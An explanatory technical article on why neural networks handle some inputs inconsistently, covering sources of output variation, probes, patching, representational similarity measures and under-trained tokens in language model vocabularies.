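# How Neural Networks Represent Inputs They Handle Inconsistently

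## What it means to handle an input inconsistently

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Image classifiers and language models are both neural networks. A good network mostly behaves predictably on inputs that resemble its training examples, but it handles some inputs inconsistently. For example, a language model may give a different date for a battle when the user rephrases the question, or a classifier may change its label after a change to the picture that nobody would notice. Researchers can study such inputs by comparing the outputs or the long lists of numbers that the network computes before producing an output. These two comparisons often lead to different conclusions, and treating one as a substitute for the other causes much confusion.

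### From input to output

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with L layers as a chain of functions, f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1. Each layer computes a new vector (a list of numbers) from the previous layer's vector. An input's representation, or hidden state, at a given layer is the vector that layer computes for it. The readout is the step that turns a hidden state into an output.

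In a language model, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each. The layers then update these vectors using attention blocks, which carry information from one token's vector to another's, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which transform each vector separately. At the end, the readout uses the last token's hidden state to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where the temperature T controls how evenly the probability is spread. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

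A vision transformer, a common type of image network, works in nearly the same way. It cuts the picture into square patches, turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, and adds one extra vector, the CLS token, which collects information from the patches. The readout computes a score for each class from the CLS token, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

The top answer depends only on the ranking of the scores. The logit margin is the difference between the scores of two candidate answers. A hidden state can move a long way without changing the answer when this margin is wide, but almost any movement can change the answer when the margin is close to zero.

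### Four ways an output can vary

Sampling repeatedly from one prompt can yield many texts, because at a temperature above zero the program draws each token at random according to the probabilities. At temperature zero it always takes the top-scoring token (greedy decoding), so the output should repeat exactly, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that it often doesn't. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives the usual reason: servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives slightly different logits. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps,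 and at all 62 the two best tokens had been less than 0.05 apart. Running each text alone twice gave identical results.

A model can respond inconsistently when the prompt changes but the request stays the same. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested small models on the same items under several prompt variants, which differed in phrasing, order of instructions, worked examples and framing. On a sentiment test, the best and worst variants were 8 percentage points apart for Phi-4-mini and 50 points apart for Mistral-7B, the larger model. On a science test, a scoring error exaggerated the effect of the prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning appeared to lower average accuracy from 0.80 to 0.14, but the scoring program had read only the first character of each reply. A better scorer put average accuracy on the same replies at 0.76.

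Retraining a network with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, can change its answer to the same input. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds. On COPA, a test of cause and effect with two options per question, the five networks averaged 73.2% accuracy, but two of them gave the same answer on only 67.6% of the questions. Two networks with that accuracy and independent errors would agree on roughly 60%.

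Variation from sampling can look like an effect of retraining. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compares sets of problems classified by difficulty using sampled attempts. Differences between the sets had seemed to come from training with different seeds, but resampling one fixed model reproduced about 81% of the disagreement.

**Small changes to the input.** A typo changes the spelling of a word but not the meaning of the sentence. The equivalent in an image is a slight change to some pixels. Readers easily recognize "reaspn" as "reason", but the typo can change the network's input before it reaches the first layer. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that one wrong letter can split a familiar word into rare or unusual token fragments.

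### Consistent, accurate and confident

A model can answer a question consistently and still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which graduate course participants drew 50 answers per question from several models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1-mini agreed less often but were no less accurate.

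Networks can also be accurate without being consistent. On COPA, the five networks were right 73.2% of the time on average, well above the 50% expected from guessing, yet two of them disagreed on about a third of the questions. Accuracy also varied considerably between seeds, so the average is a poor guide to any single network's accuracy.

A model can also be confident without being accurate. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six language models had to match three pieces of writing to their authors. Three of the models averaged between 0.69 and 1.05 correct matches, where random matching averages one, while reporting 73–88% confidence. It also matters how confidence is measured, because a model can state high confidence while its own probabilities are spread out. On a hard ten-option test, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that the confidence their models stated in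 words was 60 to 78 points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the probability the same models gave to their answer token.

### Rare, ambiguous and out-of-distribution inputs

An input is rare if inputs like it seldom occur in the training data. It is ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable reading. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data.

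Rarity, ambiguity and being out-of-distribution are different properties. The word "sphygmomanometer" is rare but has only one meaning, a device for measuring blood pressure, while the common word "bank" has two. A chest X-ray is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on photographs of animals, although a radiologist may find nothing ambiguous in it. An input can also have more than one of these properties, as a rare word with two senses does.

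Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the input or the task itself. For example, someone who reads only "she walked to the bank" cannot tell whether it means a riverbank or a financial bank. More training data would teach a model how often each sense occurs, but it would not settle which one this sentence means. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. Uncertainty about rare words and strange images is mostly epistemic. Entropy formulas try to separate the two kinds using a model's probabilities. The boundary between them depends on what counts as the input. Adding "and watched the boats go by" to the sentence removes most of the ambiguity without retraining the model.

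Rarity is also related to how much predictions vary when a model is retrained. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in their seed. These probabilities converged faster and more reliably for frequent tokens than for infrequent ones.

### Stable states and reliable outputs

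A network processes an input reliably if it gives the same correct output when the input is reworded or the network is run again or retrained. Its representation of the input is stable if the hidden state, or its distances to other hidden states, stays nearly the same under a specified change. There are cases of both reliable processing and a stable representation, of each without the other, and of neither.

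| | Reliable output | Unreliable output |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable hidden state** | A prompt runs alone, then in a batch. The two best tokens are at least 0.05 apart: the top token never changes in 31,235 steps. | A prompt runs alone, then in a batch. The two best tokens are less than 0.05 apart: the top token changes in 62 of 1,405 steps. |
| **Unstable hidden state** | A typo shifts the hidden state of a Korean question, and the answer is still correct. | A typo shifts the hidden state of a Korean question, and the answer is wrong. |

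The upper row comes from the batching experiment. Rounding disturbs the computation by a similar, tiny amount everywhere, so whether the output changes depends on the margin. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted repeated tokens, not correct ones, so the upper left cell shows only that outputs are repeatable, which is half of reliability. They also measured the disturbance only in the margin, which reflects the final hidden state along a single direction.

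The lower row comes from *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026). Jamo are the letters that make up Korean syllable blocks. The experiment took the average hidden state of clean questions that the model answered correctly and measured how far typos moved questions away from it. Questions with typos shifted in a common direction whether or not the model answered them correctly, and that direction differed from the one separating right from wrong answers on clean questions. Some shift is guaranteed because the typo questions define the common direction, but it is informative that the correctly answered ones shift too.

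These cells are meaningful only once the change to the input and the measure are specified. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) adds typos or other corruption at a fixed rate and measures one minus the cosine of the angle between the clean and corrupted hidden states, each averaged over tokens. A different measure may give a different result on the same network. For example, in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked Llama-3.2-1B how often a word occurs in a list that repeats it. When he applied the model's own readout to a late hidden state, a method called the logit lens, the top number was "12" for every list length from 8 to 15. Yet a small classifier fitted to hidden states at about the same depth recovered the length almost perfectly (R² = 0.997, where 1 is perfect). The classifier rests on only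 13 prompts, and longer lists make longer prompts, so it may have picked up prompt length rather than a count.

One part of a hidden state can also be stable when the stability of the rest is unknown. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) feeds Qwen2-7B correct and incorrect answers, each rephrased in five ways. Within a subspace chosen to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, correctness accounted for 17 times as much variance as phrasing. The rest of the hidden state may vary more with phrasing.

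Comparing representations across seeds is also difficult because the numbering of units in a layer is arbitrary. Two trained networks may hold the same information in a different order, or rotated, and would then look very different under plain cosine similarity. As Klabunde and colleagues explain, a measure has to be invariant to exactly those transformations that the researcher thinks leave representations equivalent, and people disagree about which ones these are. The choice matters even more because two networks can produce the same outputs from different hidden states.

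### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the hidden states from one layer of a network, without changing the network. For a yes-or-no property, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, w·h + b, and turns it into a probability. If the probe predicts the property for inputs it has not seen, the property is linearly readable at that layer. The classifier that recovered list length above is also a probe, but it predicts a number.

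A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such label. It is a second network that learns to approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large set, h ≈ b + Σ a_i d_i, with most of the a_i at zero. The directions are called features, and researchers can describe many of them in words by looking at the inputs that activate them. They are not necessarily better than a probe. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which SAE features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at reading out properties.

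Activation patching changes a network's computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses a version in which the researcher saves a hidden state from one run, copies it over the corresponding state in a run on a different input, and observes the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) applies this to a vision transformer that counts black shapes, using a picture with two shapes and a copy with one shape removed. Copying the removed shape's early-layer state from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the prediction from 1 to 2. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds that the conclusion can change with both how the researcher corrupts the input and how they score the effect.

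AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is useful when one outcome is much more common than the other. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied hidden states from runs with step-by-step reasoning into runs without it, and trained a probe to predict which copies would produce the right answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 17% of the copies did. A probe that always predicted failure would be right 83% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a score can have a high AUROC and still be far too high as a probability.

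### Information that the network does not use

A probe can detect a pattern in a hidden state even if no later layer uses it. In the last layers of the shape-counting network, probes on patches containing a shape recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those patches between runs no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying the state of one shape from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the answer from 1 to 2, although that shape was in both pictures. Huang and Chang suggest, as a preliminary explanation, that by the last layers the CLS token has already collected the information needed for the prediction.

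Language models show the same gap. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), changing the directions found by the lowest-error probes barely affected the output. On Llama-2-7B, the low error was partly due to overfitting, since it rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on unseen data. But the same result appeared on a small network for which the experimenters could list every possible input, so overfitting cannot explain it there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses an SAE to split the features a probe relies on into those the model also uses and those it does not. Removing the shared features changed the model's output much more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features.

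Patching provides the causal test that a probe lacks, though a successful patch may show less than it seems to. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) argues this for language models that mention candidate answers while they reason. The full hidden state just before a mention has to contain whatever the later layers need to produce it, so swapping that state will change the mention. In the paper's experiment, the swaps changed mentions on a large scale, but the model's final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap.

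## Same answers from different internal representations

Two networks can give identical outputs for every possible input and still compute them from different hidden states. Nobody can list all the ways this happens in a large network, but the mathematics is tractable for a network with two layers and no nonlinear step. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives the complete set of weights that solve a given task equally well in such a network.

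### Changing the hidden states but not the output

Their network multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W1 to get the hidden state, h = W1x, then multiplies the hidden state by a readout matrix W2 to get the output, W2W1x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W1 with QW1 and W2 with W2Q⁻¹ changes every hidden state from W1x to QW1x but leaves the output the same, because W2Q⁻¹QW1x = W2W1x. A rotation preserves the distances and angles between hidden states, but a Q that stretches or shears generally changes them.

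Suppose W1 and W2 are both the 2×2 identity matrix, so that the network returns its input, and let Q = [[1, 0.9], [0, 0.1]]. In the original network, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have hidden states with a cosine of 0. In the altered network, their hidden states are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), with a cosine of 0.994. Someone comparing these hidden states by cosine would conclude that the altered network treats the two inputs as near duplicates. Yet the new readout, Q⁻¹ = [[1, −9], [0, 10]], recovers both inputs exactly. For the second input, it computes 0.9 − 9 × 0.1 = 0 and 10 × 0.1 = 1.

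The altered network is fragile because its readout needs large weights to separate two hidden states that lie so close together. Both networks map the input (0, 1) to (0, 1). Raising the bottom-right entry of W1 by 0.01 changes the original network's output to (0, 1.01) and the altered network's output to (−0.09, 1.10). More generally, if every entry of W1 receives independent noise of the same size, the output variance is proportional to the sum of the squared readout weights. That sum is 2 for the identity and 1 + 81 + 100 = 182 for Q⁻¹, so the noise causes 91 times as much output variance in the altered network.

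### Which solutions fix the similarities between inputs

The representational similarity matrix is the table of dot products between all pairs of hidden states. Braun and colleagues sort solutions into four classes and work out whether the training data alone determine this matrix in each class. All four classes reach the lowest possible squared error on the training data, but they differ in what else they minimise. Below, X is the matrix of training inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

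| Class of solution | Also minimises | Similarities between inputs | Lowest expected loss under |
|---|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | free | no guarantee |
| Least-squares | ‖W2W1‖² | free | input noise |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W1X‖² + ‖W2‖² | fixed | weight noise |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖² | fixed | input noise |

The task constrains the hidden states of a general solution very little. In one demonstration, every item in the task had a place in a hierarchy, and the experimenters chose a general solution whose hidden states, plotted as points, formed a picture of an elephant. The error stayed at its minimum, although the similarities between items no longer reflected the hierarchy. Least-squares solutions allow the same freedom. In both classes, the hidden states may also carry information about the input that the task doesn't need, as long as the readout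 cancels it.

Networks within either minimum-norm class can differ only by rotations and reflections, which preserve every dot product. The two classes can still produce different similarities. On the hierarchy task, minimising the representation norm made items more similar the closer they were in the hierarchy, while minimising the weight norm mixed the hierarchy with similarities among the raw inputs. The classes coincide when the inputs are whitened, meaning that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The two inputs in the example above meet this condition up to a common scale. The identity network in that example belongs to both classes, and the altered network belongs to neither.

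The last column of the table follows from where the noise enters. Noise in the input passes through both matrices, so its effect on the output depends only on the product W2W1, in which Q cancels. Test error also depends only on outputs. A network whose hidden states form the shape of an elephant can therefore generalise as well, and be as robust to noisy inputs, as possible.

Noise in the weights enters between the two matrices, where Q does not cancel. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss grows with ‖W1X‖² + ‖W2‖². Stretching the hidden states along one direction by a factor a multiplies that direction's share of the first term by a² and its share of the second by 1/a². The sum is smallest at one value of a, so minimising it determines how far each direction is stretched and leaves only the rotation undetermined. In the example, shearing the hidden states lowers the first term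 from 2 to 1.82 and raises the second from 2 to 182.

None of this shows that training finds the minimum-norm solutions, and the analysis makes no assumption about the learning algorithm. Braun and colleagues do note that it fits evidence that gradient descent tends to favour certain kinds of solution, and they suggest that regularisation towards small weights could have the same effect.

A method for interpreting one network's hidden states may fail on another network that gives the same answers. When the experimenters let a network's weights drift at random among values that all solve the task, a linear decoder fitted to the starting hidden states soon stopped working. Regression from one network's hidden states to another's was also misleading, because its success depended more on the class of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. The features of a sparse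 autoencoder can also vary between random seeds.

### Nonlinear networks and dropout

An arbitrary Q no longer cancels once the network has a nonlinear step such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Applying ReLU to a mixture of neurons is not the same as applying it to each neuron and then mixing the results. Some changes still leave the network's outputs exactly the same: reordering the neurons, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, splitting a neuron into two copies with half the outgoing weight each, or adding neurons with no outgoing weights. No one has a full list of such changes for general nonlinear networks.

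Braun and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They reshaped its hidden states for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image. This condition is looser than keeping the outputs identical, since scores can change without changing the label. But the changes listed above, which do keep the outputs identical, were also enough to produce a similarity matrix that no longer reflected the task.

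In a further test, the researchers applied such changes to networks from eight random initialisations and added noise. As noise was added to the weights, rescaled networks and those with extra or duplicated neurons lost accuracy faster than the originals. Duplication reduced accuracy less than the other changes because the copies average out some of the noise. Noise in the inputs reduced accuracy only in networks with added weights in input directions that the training images never used. With almost no noise, all the networks had the same test error. These results match the linear theory, but they come from small networks and a handful of chosen transformations and are not a proof.

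The training method also affects how consistent the internal geometry is across networks. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) trained digit classifiers with and without dropout, which switches off a random share of the hidden neurons (here 20%) at each training step. Lässig then shuffled a network's ten output neurons and tried to recover which digit each one stood for, using only the cosines between their incoming weights. To do this, Lässig averaged these cosines over five networks whose output order was known, then searched all 3,628,800 orderings of the test network's output neurons for the closest match.

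This method recovered the digit for 100% of output neurons in dropout networks and 38% in standard ones, compared with 10% for guessing. The two kinds of network classified digits almost equally well. In standard networks, the correct ordering fitted only slightly better than many wrong ones. The test covered ten networks for each training method, and the figures depend on the decoder. A trained decoder recovered 75% in dropout networks and 25% in standard ones.

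Dropout disturbs the middle of the network during training, so it may favour a consistent geometry for much the same reason that weight noise does in the linear case. Lässig didn't test that explanation, and one result counts against a simple version of it. For input neurons, the decoder recovered a pixel's distance from the image's centre more accurately in standard networks than in dropout networks (R² of 0.844 against 0.695).

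### What counts as similar

Klabunde and colleagues list six groups of transformations that researchers commonly treat as irrelevant when comparing representations: reordering neurons, rotating or reflecting, rescaling everything equally, applying any invertible linear map, shifting by a constant, and combining a linear map with a shift. The identity network and its altered version get a perfect score from a measure that is unaffected by any invertible linear map, but not from one that is unaffected only by rotation and rescaling.

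Two representations can be treated as equivalent if an invertible linear map relates them, because a following linear layer could undo that map. But such maps can affect training, and when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, this criterion would count all full-rank representations as equivalent.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' similarity matrices and gives a score from 0 to 1, is stricter. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their seed. By PWCCA, which looks for correlated directions in the two sets of hidden states, changing the seed could make more difference than moving several layers up or down within one network. But by CKA, layer 7 of one network was more similar to layer 7 of the other than to layer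 4 or layer 10 of its own network.

*All Roads Lead to Rome?* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used an even more permissive method, fitting an invertible neural network to map the hidden states of one BERT onto those of another. The 25 models it compared differed only in their seed. Shallow layers matched better than deep ones, and the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others, matched better than the hidden states. The researchers also tested the method on a mapping they had generated themselves, and it recovered that mapping far more closely than linear methods did. However, they had generated the mapping with an invertible network of the same kind, which gave their method an advantage.

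In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) define both kinds of similarity in terms of information. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the correct answer that the other lacks, and representationally similar if neither contains information about the *input* that the other lacks. Representational similarity is therefore functional similarity on the most demanding task, reconstructing the input. If one network keeps the colour of a handwritten digit and another discards it, their representations may be functionally similar for naming the digit but not for naming the colour.

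A hidden state may contain information that no simple readout can extract, so they count only usable information, I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z). Here V is a chosen family of predictors, such as all linear ones. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest loss a predictor from V can reach on the target Y without the hidden state Z as input, and H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest loss with Z as input. Richer families make representations look more alike. For example, the identity network and its twin are equivalent if V allows any linear map but dissimilar if V allows only rotations.

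Under these definitions, representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but not the reverse. Braun and colleagues, however, claim that two networks can have the same representation and different functions. Both claims are true because the two groups define function differently. Braun and colleagues mean the input-output map that the network actually computes, so changing W2 while keeping W1 can give a different function from identical hidden states. Almudévar and Ortega mean what the best available readout could compute, which is the same for identical hidden states. Braun and colleagues' definition is the one to use when asking why a model gave a particular answer, because the answer depends on the actual readout.

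The two groups agree that the same function can come from different representations, and Almudévar and Ortega often found this. They compared layers of 58 trained vision models by stitching: they fed one network's hidden state through a fitted map into the later layers of another and measured how much accuracy remained. As representational similarity approached 1, the chance of keeping more than 95% of the accuracy also approached 1. But many pairs kept that much accuracy with low representational similarity. Stitching also often worked in one direction but not the other, so a single successful stitch doesn't establish that two representations match. They compared only networks of the same broad type and included no transformers.

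**Geometric stability.** Rotating a layer's hidden states doesn't change their CKA score, but it can change what a researcher finds by examining only some of the neurons. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) proposes a measure for this case called Shesha. It randomly splits the coordinates of one network's hidden states into two halves, computes the cosine distance between every pair of inputs in each half, and correlates the two rankings of distances. The score is the average over many random splits, 30 by default. A score near 1 means that the same inputs are similar in both halves, and a score near 0 means that the halves have little in common.

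Rotating a representation can destroy this property without losing any information. When Raju rotated a stable representation so that each coordinate held one principal component, its stability score fell from 0.903 to near zero, while CKA between the two versions stayed at 1.000. Conversely, deleting the largest principal component cut CKA with the original to 0.27 but left stability at 0.95.

A model can have a low stability score and still be good. Among 170 pretrained vision models, DINOv2 transferred well to new tasks but was in the bottom quarter for stability on five of six datasets. A low score is mostly a warning for people who probe subsets of neurons. Once Raju controlled for how well the hidden states suited the task, models with higher stability had less variation between such probes on five of the six datasets. Each score comes from a single network, so it doesn't show whether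 another seed would produce the same hidden states.

### Single inputs across seeds

An average score over a whole dataset can hide a few inputs on which two networks differ sharply. *Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning* (Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes predictive multiplicity, where equally good models give different predictions, from representational multiplicity, where their internal representations differ. Both can be counted input by input.

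*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) defines the disagreement rate as the share of test inputs x for which f(x, θ) ≠ f(x, θ′), where θ and θ′ are the weights of two trained networks. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Ren and colleagues cite a rate of about 8% between models fine-tuned with different random seeds. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) recounts a finding by Jiang and colleagues that the disagreement rate between two independently trained copies of a network closely matches their test error. If the copies always made the same mistakes, they would never disagree, and if their mistakes never overlapped, they would disagree at twice the error rate. The observed rate is about halfway between, so some inputs are hard for both networks, while errors on others depend on randomness in training. The match between disagreement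 and error is also why disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, can serve as an estimate of uncertainty.

Models disagree most where they perform poorly. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) used pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to score language models trained with three seeds. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the mean gap between the best and worst seed was 0.061 overall, but 0.177 for one marker of clausal complements, where accuracy averaged only 75.2%. These are gaps in average scores, so two seeds with no gap may still fail on different sentences.

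When models sample their answers, some of this disagreement is sampling noise. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* shows that making more attempts reduces this noise but does not eliminate it. With 128 attempts per problem, two evaluations of the same model still disagreed by 0.123 on which problems belonged in a difficulty set. The disagreement between two seeds was 0.166, though only one pair of seeds was available.

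Networks can agree on an answer but reach it in different ways. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained text classifiers with ten seeds each and ranked the words in each text by importance, mainly using attention weights. On average, 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds. In one example, two networks gave the same correct label with high confidence while attending to completely different words. The predicted probabilities varied most when they were close to 0.5, where the logit margin is near zero.

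*Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) introduces a score for finding individual inputs whose hidden states are unstable across networks. To compare two networks, they list the dot products between the input's hidden state and those of all the other inputs in each network, then take the cosine between the two lists. The score is high if the input has the same neighbours in both networks, and rotating either network's hidden states doesn't affect it. They applied it to pairs of ResNet-18 image classifiers trained from different random initialisations on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Networks like these typically have a CKA above 0.9 in the layer before the readout, but an average of 710 of the 10,000 test images scored below 0.85.

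Those images were mostly the ones on which the two networks' predictions disagreed, and most of them were misclassified. Some of this link is expected, because when two classifiers disagree, at least one must be wrong. Also, in the last layer before the readout, an image represented near cats in one network and near dogs in the other will tend to get different labels. The result does show that the instability is concentrated in particular images, but it would be stronger evidence if it came from an earlier layer.

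Kolling and colleagues also altered 10% of the test images in various ways to make them unlike the training data, and these scored lower than the untouched images. They call the altered images out-of-distribution, although the images did not come from a new source. One type of alteration was adversarial, meaning that they computed it to mislead a network. They used only one of the two networks to compute it, so a difference between the networks is hardly surprising.

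The connection with errors is much weaker when the models differ in more than their seed. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, compared vision models with different designs and training objectives, including CLIP and DINOv2. For each image, they measured what share of its 50 nearest neighbours in one model were also its nearest neighbours in the others. Disagreement on this measure correlated only weakly with the errors of a linear classifier on CLIP's hidden states, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.18 over nine datasets. This means that, of two images picked at random, the one with more disagreement has the larger error roughly 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.32 on photographs of food but 0.09 on cars and satellite images.

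Much of this disagreement could still be predicted from a single model. A small network given only one model's hidden state for an image predicted the overlap with a correlation between 0.70 and 0.77, depending on the model. Part of that correlation could reflect the model's own contribution to the overlap, but CLIP's hidden states also predicted the agreement among three other models, with a correlation of 0.58. The hidden state therefore contains some information about whether other networks will represent the input differently. The predictor was less accurate on unfamiliar data. When it used CLIP's hidden states, its correlation was 0.73 on images with slight random noise and 0.39 on those with the heaviest noise.

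## Rare tokens and rare training examples

Rarity can make a network handle an input badly, but for different reasons in language models and image classifiers. A language model has separate vectors for each token in its vocabulary, and training may barely change a rare token's vectors. An image classifier uses the same weights for every picture, but a rare picture is difficult because few other training examples indicate what its label should be.

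### How a token can be in the vocabulary but not in the training data

Most language models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build the vocabulary, a program starts from single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats this many times. The tokenizer then splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order.

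Developers usually build a tokenizer separately from the model, on a smaller dataset. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) trace under-trained tokens, which appeared rarely or never in the model's training data, to this separation. The most famous is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. It is under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on other data, though the same test did not confirm that it is under-trained in GPT-2. The effect is clearer with the GPT-NeoX-20B tokenizer. Its developers used one dataset for both the tokenizer and the model, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in that model. They confirmed 178 in OLMo v1.7, which uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data.

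BPE also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. It built "TheNitromeFan" from "TheNitrome", which is still a token but now occurs only where "Fan" doesn't follow. A single document can be enough to create a token. The code model StarCoder2 has several long tokens from one Java file that repeats a string of dummy Latin, and tokens for some Swiss German words from a list of solutions to a word game. *From Where Words Come* (2026) reports that 44% of the under-trained tokens in the 3B version of StarCoder2 come from variable names and their parts, which it attributes to overfitting to large code repositories.

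### What training does to an unused token

A token's input vector is what the first layer receives when the token occurs in a text. If the token never occurs in the training data, the loss doesn't depend on this vector, so its gradient is zero. Only weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step, can then change the vector, pulling it towards zero over a long training run. Without weight decay, the vector keeps its random initial value and contains no information about the string the token stands for.

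The output vector u_i belongs to the readout, which computes the token's score as u_i·h from the last hidden state h. The softmax function compares all the scores, so every output vector receives a gradient at every step. For the usual loss, −log p_target, that gradient is

(p_i − 1[i is the target])·h,

where p_i is the probability the model gives token i, and the bracket is 1 if i is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent moves u_i in the opposite direction. With learning rate η, a token that is the target moves towards h by η(1 − p_i)h, and any other token moves away from h by ηp_i h. If a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and all are equally likely at first, these steps are 0.99998ηh and 0.00002ηh.

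An unused token is never the target, so its output vector only moves away from the hidden states. After many steps, the vector equals its random starting value minus η Σ p_i h, summed over all steps. This sum is nearly the same for every unused token, because the hidden states are the same and the tokens' probabilities start out about equal. Once the sum outweighs the random starting values, the output vectors of unused tokens point in nearly the same direction. The updates shrink as p_i approaches zero. Most developers use optimisers that rescale the gradient, which changes the size of the steps but still gives unused tokens similar updates.

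Some models tie the input and output vectors by using one matrix for both. In these models, unused tokens end up with similar input vectors too, so the network has little to distinguish them by, even when they represent unrelated strings.

### Finding under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo turn these effects into a detector that needs the model's weights but not its training data:

1. They set aside tokens that encode only part of a character, and tokens that the tokenizer never produces. To find the unreachable ones, they convert each token to text, tokenize that text, and check whether the same token comes back.
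2. If the model has separate input and output vectors, they rank tokens by the length of the input vector, shortest first.
3. If the model ties them, they average the output vectors of some tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, to get a reference u_ref. They then rank tokens by cosine distance from u_ref, nearest first.
4. They test the top 2% with three prompts that should make almost any ordinary token repeat. For example, one describes a device that copies its input and shows the token going in and coming out many times.
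5. They let the model generate three tokens for each prompt and confirm a candidate if its probability stays below 1% throughout.

OLMo's training data is public, so the ranking could be checked against real token counts. The two correlated strongly over the whole range, not only among the rarest tokens. Running the repetition test on all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191, of which 175 were in the top 2% of the ranking.

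| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 639 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 2,966 |
| Command R | 255,029 | 306 | 5,012 |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 75 | 5,012 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 5,117 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 5,117 |

Confirmed under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. The method tests at most about 2% of the vocabulary, so it can't confirm more than that. Qwen1.5 32B failed to repeat 83% of the candidates, so there are probably more under-trained tokens among those the method didn't test.

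A short input vector is good evidence that a token was rare in training only if the developers applied weight decay to the vector. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo would have needed the output vectors for that model. A commenter on *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, which looks for traces of the training data in the weights of an OpenAI model, likewise objects that a vector's length depends on several factors and that inferring rarity from it assumes a particular training setup.

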